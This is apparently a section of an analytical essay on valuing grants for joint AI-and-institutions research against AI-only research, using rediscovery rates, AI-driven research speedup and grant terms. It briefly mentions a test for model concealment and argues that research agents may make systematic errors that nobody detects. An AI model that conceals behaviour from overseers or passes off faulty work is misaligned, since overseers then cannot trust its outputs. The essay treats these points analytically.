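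### Testing the AI-only side

The funder needs something to compare with the joint grant. Suppose she also gave £200,000 to an AI-only team, which found a way to make models less sycophantic. More people want this, so it is worth 36 units a year, again for five years. But many other teams were looking for it, and without this team there would have been a 60% chance each year that one of them found it.

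| What the funder tests | Joint grant, units per £100,000 | AI-only grant, units per £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The joint grant only | 14 | 90 |
| Time gained for both, the role of the approach for the joint grant only | 14 | 19 |
| Both questions for both grants | 14 | 10 |

In the first row, the AI-only team gets credit for all five years, as though nobody else would ever have found the method. People usually treat the default approach this way, since nobody asks AI-only researchers to prove that they needed to leave institutions out. This compares the joint grant's added value with the AI-only grant's total value, so nearly any joint result would look worse.

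For the last row, the funder has to ask whether the same people would have found the method if they had spent part of their time on institutions. The table again uses 50%. The true figure for AI-only research may well be lower, because a joint team also reads the AI literature and would have lost only some time. If she is choosing between two groups as they stand, she can leave this question out, provided she does so for both. The joint grant then scores 28 and the AI-only grant 19.

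She also has to count the grants that produced nothing. If one in three joint grants and two in five AI-only grants yield a result like this, the joint score per grant falls to 9.3 and the AI-only score to 7.8. The joint score assumes that AI-only research would have reached the concealment test at a rate of 30% a year. At 60%, the joint score is 4.3, and the two scores are equal at about 37%.

The funder can use the break-even rate to decide what to find out, even when the numbers are too rough for the score to be useful. More interviews about the notebook wouldn't change a choice between these two groups, but a better search for parallel work might. If no plausible rate would change her decision, she can stop investigating and save the money.

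The rate could be above or below 37%. If 30% and 60% are equally likely, the joint group scores 6.8 and the AI-only team 7.8, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If she has £200,000 to give, she could reasonably offer each group £100,000 for a year and collect better evidence in the meantime.

### When AI does more of the research

AI agents could change these rates within the life of a grant. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a forum post, responds to the common argument that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) makes little difference now because aligned AI systems could do it later. It argues that alignment research deserves a discount for the same reason, since AI companies plan to delegate much of it to AI. A funder who discounts a joint grant because agents will soon do the work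 has to discount the AI-only grant too, and by more if its work is easier to delegate.

The post also gives reasons for people to do some of the work anyway. They learn to recognise good research, a skill they will need to judge what AI produces. They also find out how hard the problem is, and their early work steers the systems that take over. All of these reasons could apply to joint research. The post names reducing races between AI companies as non-technical work that is hard to delegate.

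If AI-only research became twice as fast, two years of searching would fit into one. A 30% yearly chance would become 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and the time gained by a finished joint result would fall from 2.3 years to 1.4. For a new grant, the speed of the joint team matters too. Suppose both sides start on a problem today, and a joint result gains nothing if AI-only researchers finish first. The expected years gained are:

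| | Joint team needs two years | Joint team needs one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only research at its present speed | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| AI-only research twice as fast | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If AI-only research speeds up and joint research doesn't, the joint study loses most of its credit. If both speed up equally, each joint result gains 0.7 years instead of 1.1, but the team has time for a second project. If that project tackles an equally new problem, the two together gain 1.3 years, slightly more than the one project gained before.

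The evidence on actual speed is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed ways to track it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint also reports that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. The percentages measure Claude's share of the work, not how fast results arrive.

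Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, but productivity rises much more than progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. She estimates that doubling overall progress might take a tenfold increase in labour. A funder who multiplied AI-only research speed by 12 would conclude that the joint group had gained less than three months. Two is therefore a better guess for the multiplier, though even that comes from well-specified tasks in one company's capability research.

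Agents also seem to help more with carrying out ideas than with having them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success at research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that some of the overall rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. It also reports that OpenAI staff working on the first stage of training attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Staff working on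 later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this more directly by asking agents to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but the task is close to what rediscovery requires.

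So automation may greatly raise the AI-only rate for some results and barely change it for others. *desiderata of good problems to hand off to ais*, another forum post, expects the largest gains where many agents can work in parallel on short tasks, as in much empirical research, and the smallest where a theory has to overcome obstacles one at a time. It adds that AI companies will probably direct most of the agents and choose problems whose value their own employees can see. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. That includes a test for concealment but not a theory of how communities come to hold values. The joint group's most useful result may therefore be the one that agents would soon have found without it.

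How companies allocate effort matters as well as speed. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety, according to Mint. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Funders outside these companies can check little of this, because the evidence depends almost entirely on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

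She should also check that an agent's result works before she treats it as a parallel. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, on tasks without clear criteria for success, agents will make systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A persuasive but faulty concealment test would not have given users what the joint group did.

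For the invented grant, a compromise is to assume 30% a year for the first two years and 60% after that. The joint test then gains 1.9 years. A late rise in the rate reduces the gain less than one might expect, because much of the gain comes in the first two years.

### Value outside the comparison with AI-only research

Joint groups have a good reply, which is that AI-only researchers would never look for some of their results. Suppose a group's work on concealment leads it to discover that hospital staff report more errors when different managers handle discipline and rotas. The AI-only rediscovery rate is practically zero, so the gain under the formula is the full five years. But people who study hospitals might have found the same thing, and if their rediscovery rate is 30% a year, the gain is again 2.3 years. The group could support its claim with a hospital that changed its rotas because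 of the finding, and with specialists in error reporting who, without knowing the source, say they wouldn't have looked there. The funder would still have to decide how much she values results about hospitals.

A shared vocabulary is harder to value. Papers that use the group's terms are weak evidence, because people can adopt a word without understanding each other any better. A small experiment would be more informative. Pairs of one engineer and one regulator could draft a rule for reporting AI incidents, half of them with the group's glossary and half after an ordinary briefing of the same length. Both members of each pair would then say what their rule requires in ten awkward cases. If pairs with the glossary disagree less often, that suggests the vocabulary helps them understand each other.

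Another reason to fund joint work is that AI-only researchers might all be wrong in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-only methods can never produce the concealment test, and otherwise the rate is 30%. The expected gain is then 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 5, or about 2.6 years. Allowing for this risk adds about three months to the estimate. The funder shouldn't add a separate bonus for diversity, because that would count the same benefit twice.

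To show that it provides insurance, a group should name the AI-only belief it thinks is mistaken and the observation that would show who is right. Its registered predictions should also differ from those of the AI-only panel, because a group that makes the same forecasts as everyone else is unlikely to be right when they are wrong, even if it talks about courts and markets. The insurance argument is much stronger for funding one or two good joint groups than for funding ten, since additional groups may share the first group's mistakes.

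### How groups will respond to scoring

Once a score affects funding, people will try to raise it. A joint group can describe its result so narrowly that no rival's work matches it, or claim that nobody else would ever have found it. The funder can set the description in advance, based on what users need. She can also ask the group for the probability that no equivalent result will appear within three years, and record how accurate such estimates turn out to be.

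The score also pushes groups away from crowded problems. A result worth 100 units a year with a 60% rediscovery rate earns about 108 units of credit. An obscure result worth 24 units a year earns slightly more if its rediscovery rate is only 3%. Choosing the obscure problem may be right for a single extra team, since the crowded one doesn't need it. But if every team does the same, the crowd disperses and the 60% rate no longer holds. Funders of an important, crowded problem should therefore judge their grants on that problem together and set aside some money for checking other people's results.

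A group loses credit whenever a rival gets close to its result, so it gains by sharing drafts late, leaving parallel work out of its references and keeping AI-only researchers away from its seminars. The funder can count the first shared draft as the date of the result, so that the group doesn't lose credit by sharing early. She can also promise that parallel work the group reports itself won't reduce its current grant, but that concealing parallel work it knew about will count against renewal.

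### Terms to write into the grant

The invented joint group is to receive £100,000 for one year from 1 February 2027. The funder could write these terms into the agreement:

1. Before the first payment, the group deposits a dated claim with a third party, in the same four-part form as the claim about the concealment test. The deposit matters because people can't verify a date they never saw. When Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of a training run from November to January, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

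2. The group archives all drafts, code versions and notes on failed attempts, and an evaluator may read them. If the group withholds anything, the evaluator may say so publicly and say whether her conclusions depend on it. METR had this right at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

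3. The group registers at least eight predictions by 1 April, on at least four unrelated ideas. An AI-only panel forecasts the same questions, and the funder sets aside the money for every experiment.

4. The agreement names the AI-only team that received the other £100,000 as the comparison. That team accepts the same terms on claims, drafts and predictions, and the same evaluator assesses both.

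5. The review takes place on 1 November 2027. The evaluator repeats the search for parallel work and estimates the rediscovery rates again, since the speed of AI research may have changed. She also gives AI agents a neutral description of each team's problem and records whether they propose its central idea.

6. The funder stops supporting the joint framing if the group's own records show that it had a working result before it used the framing, or if the top of its credit range is below the AI-only team's central estimate. She can still fund the people for other work. She doubles the grant if the bottom of the range is above that estimate for two separate results. If neither happens, she may renew once at the same size, and the group and the evaluator must first agree on which missing piece of evidence would settle the question.
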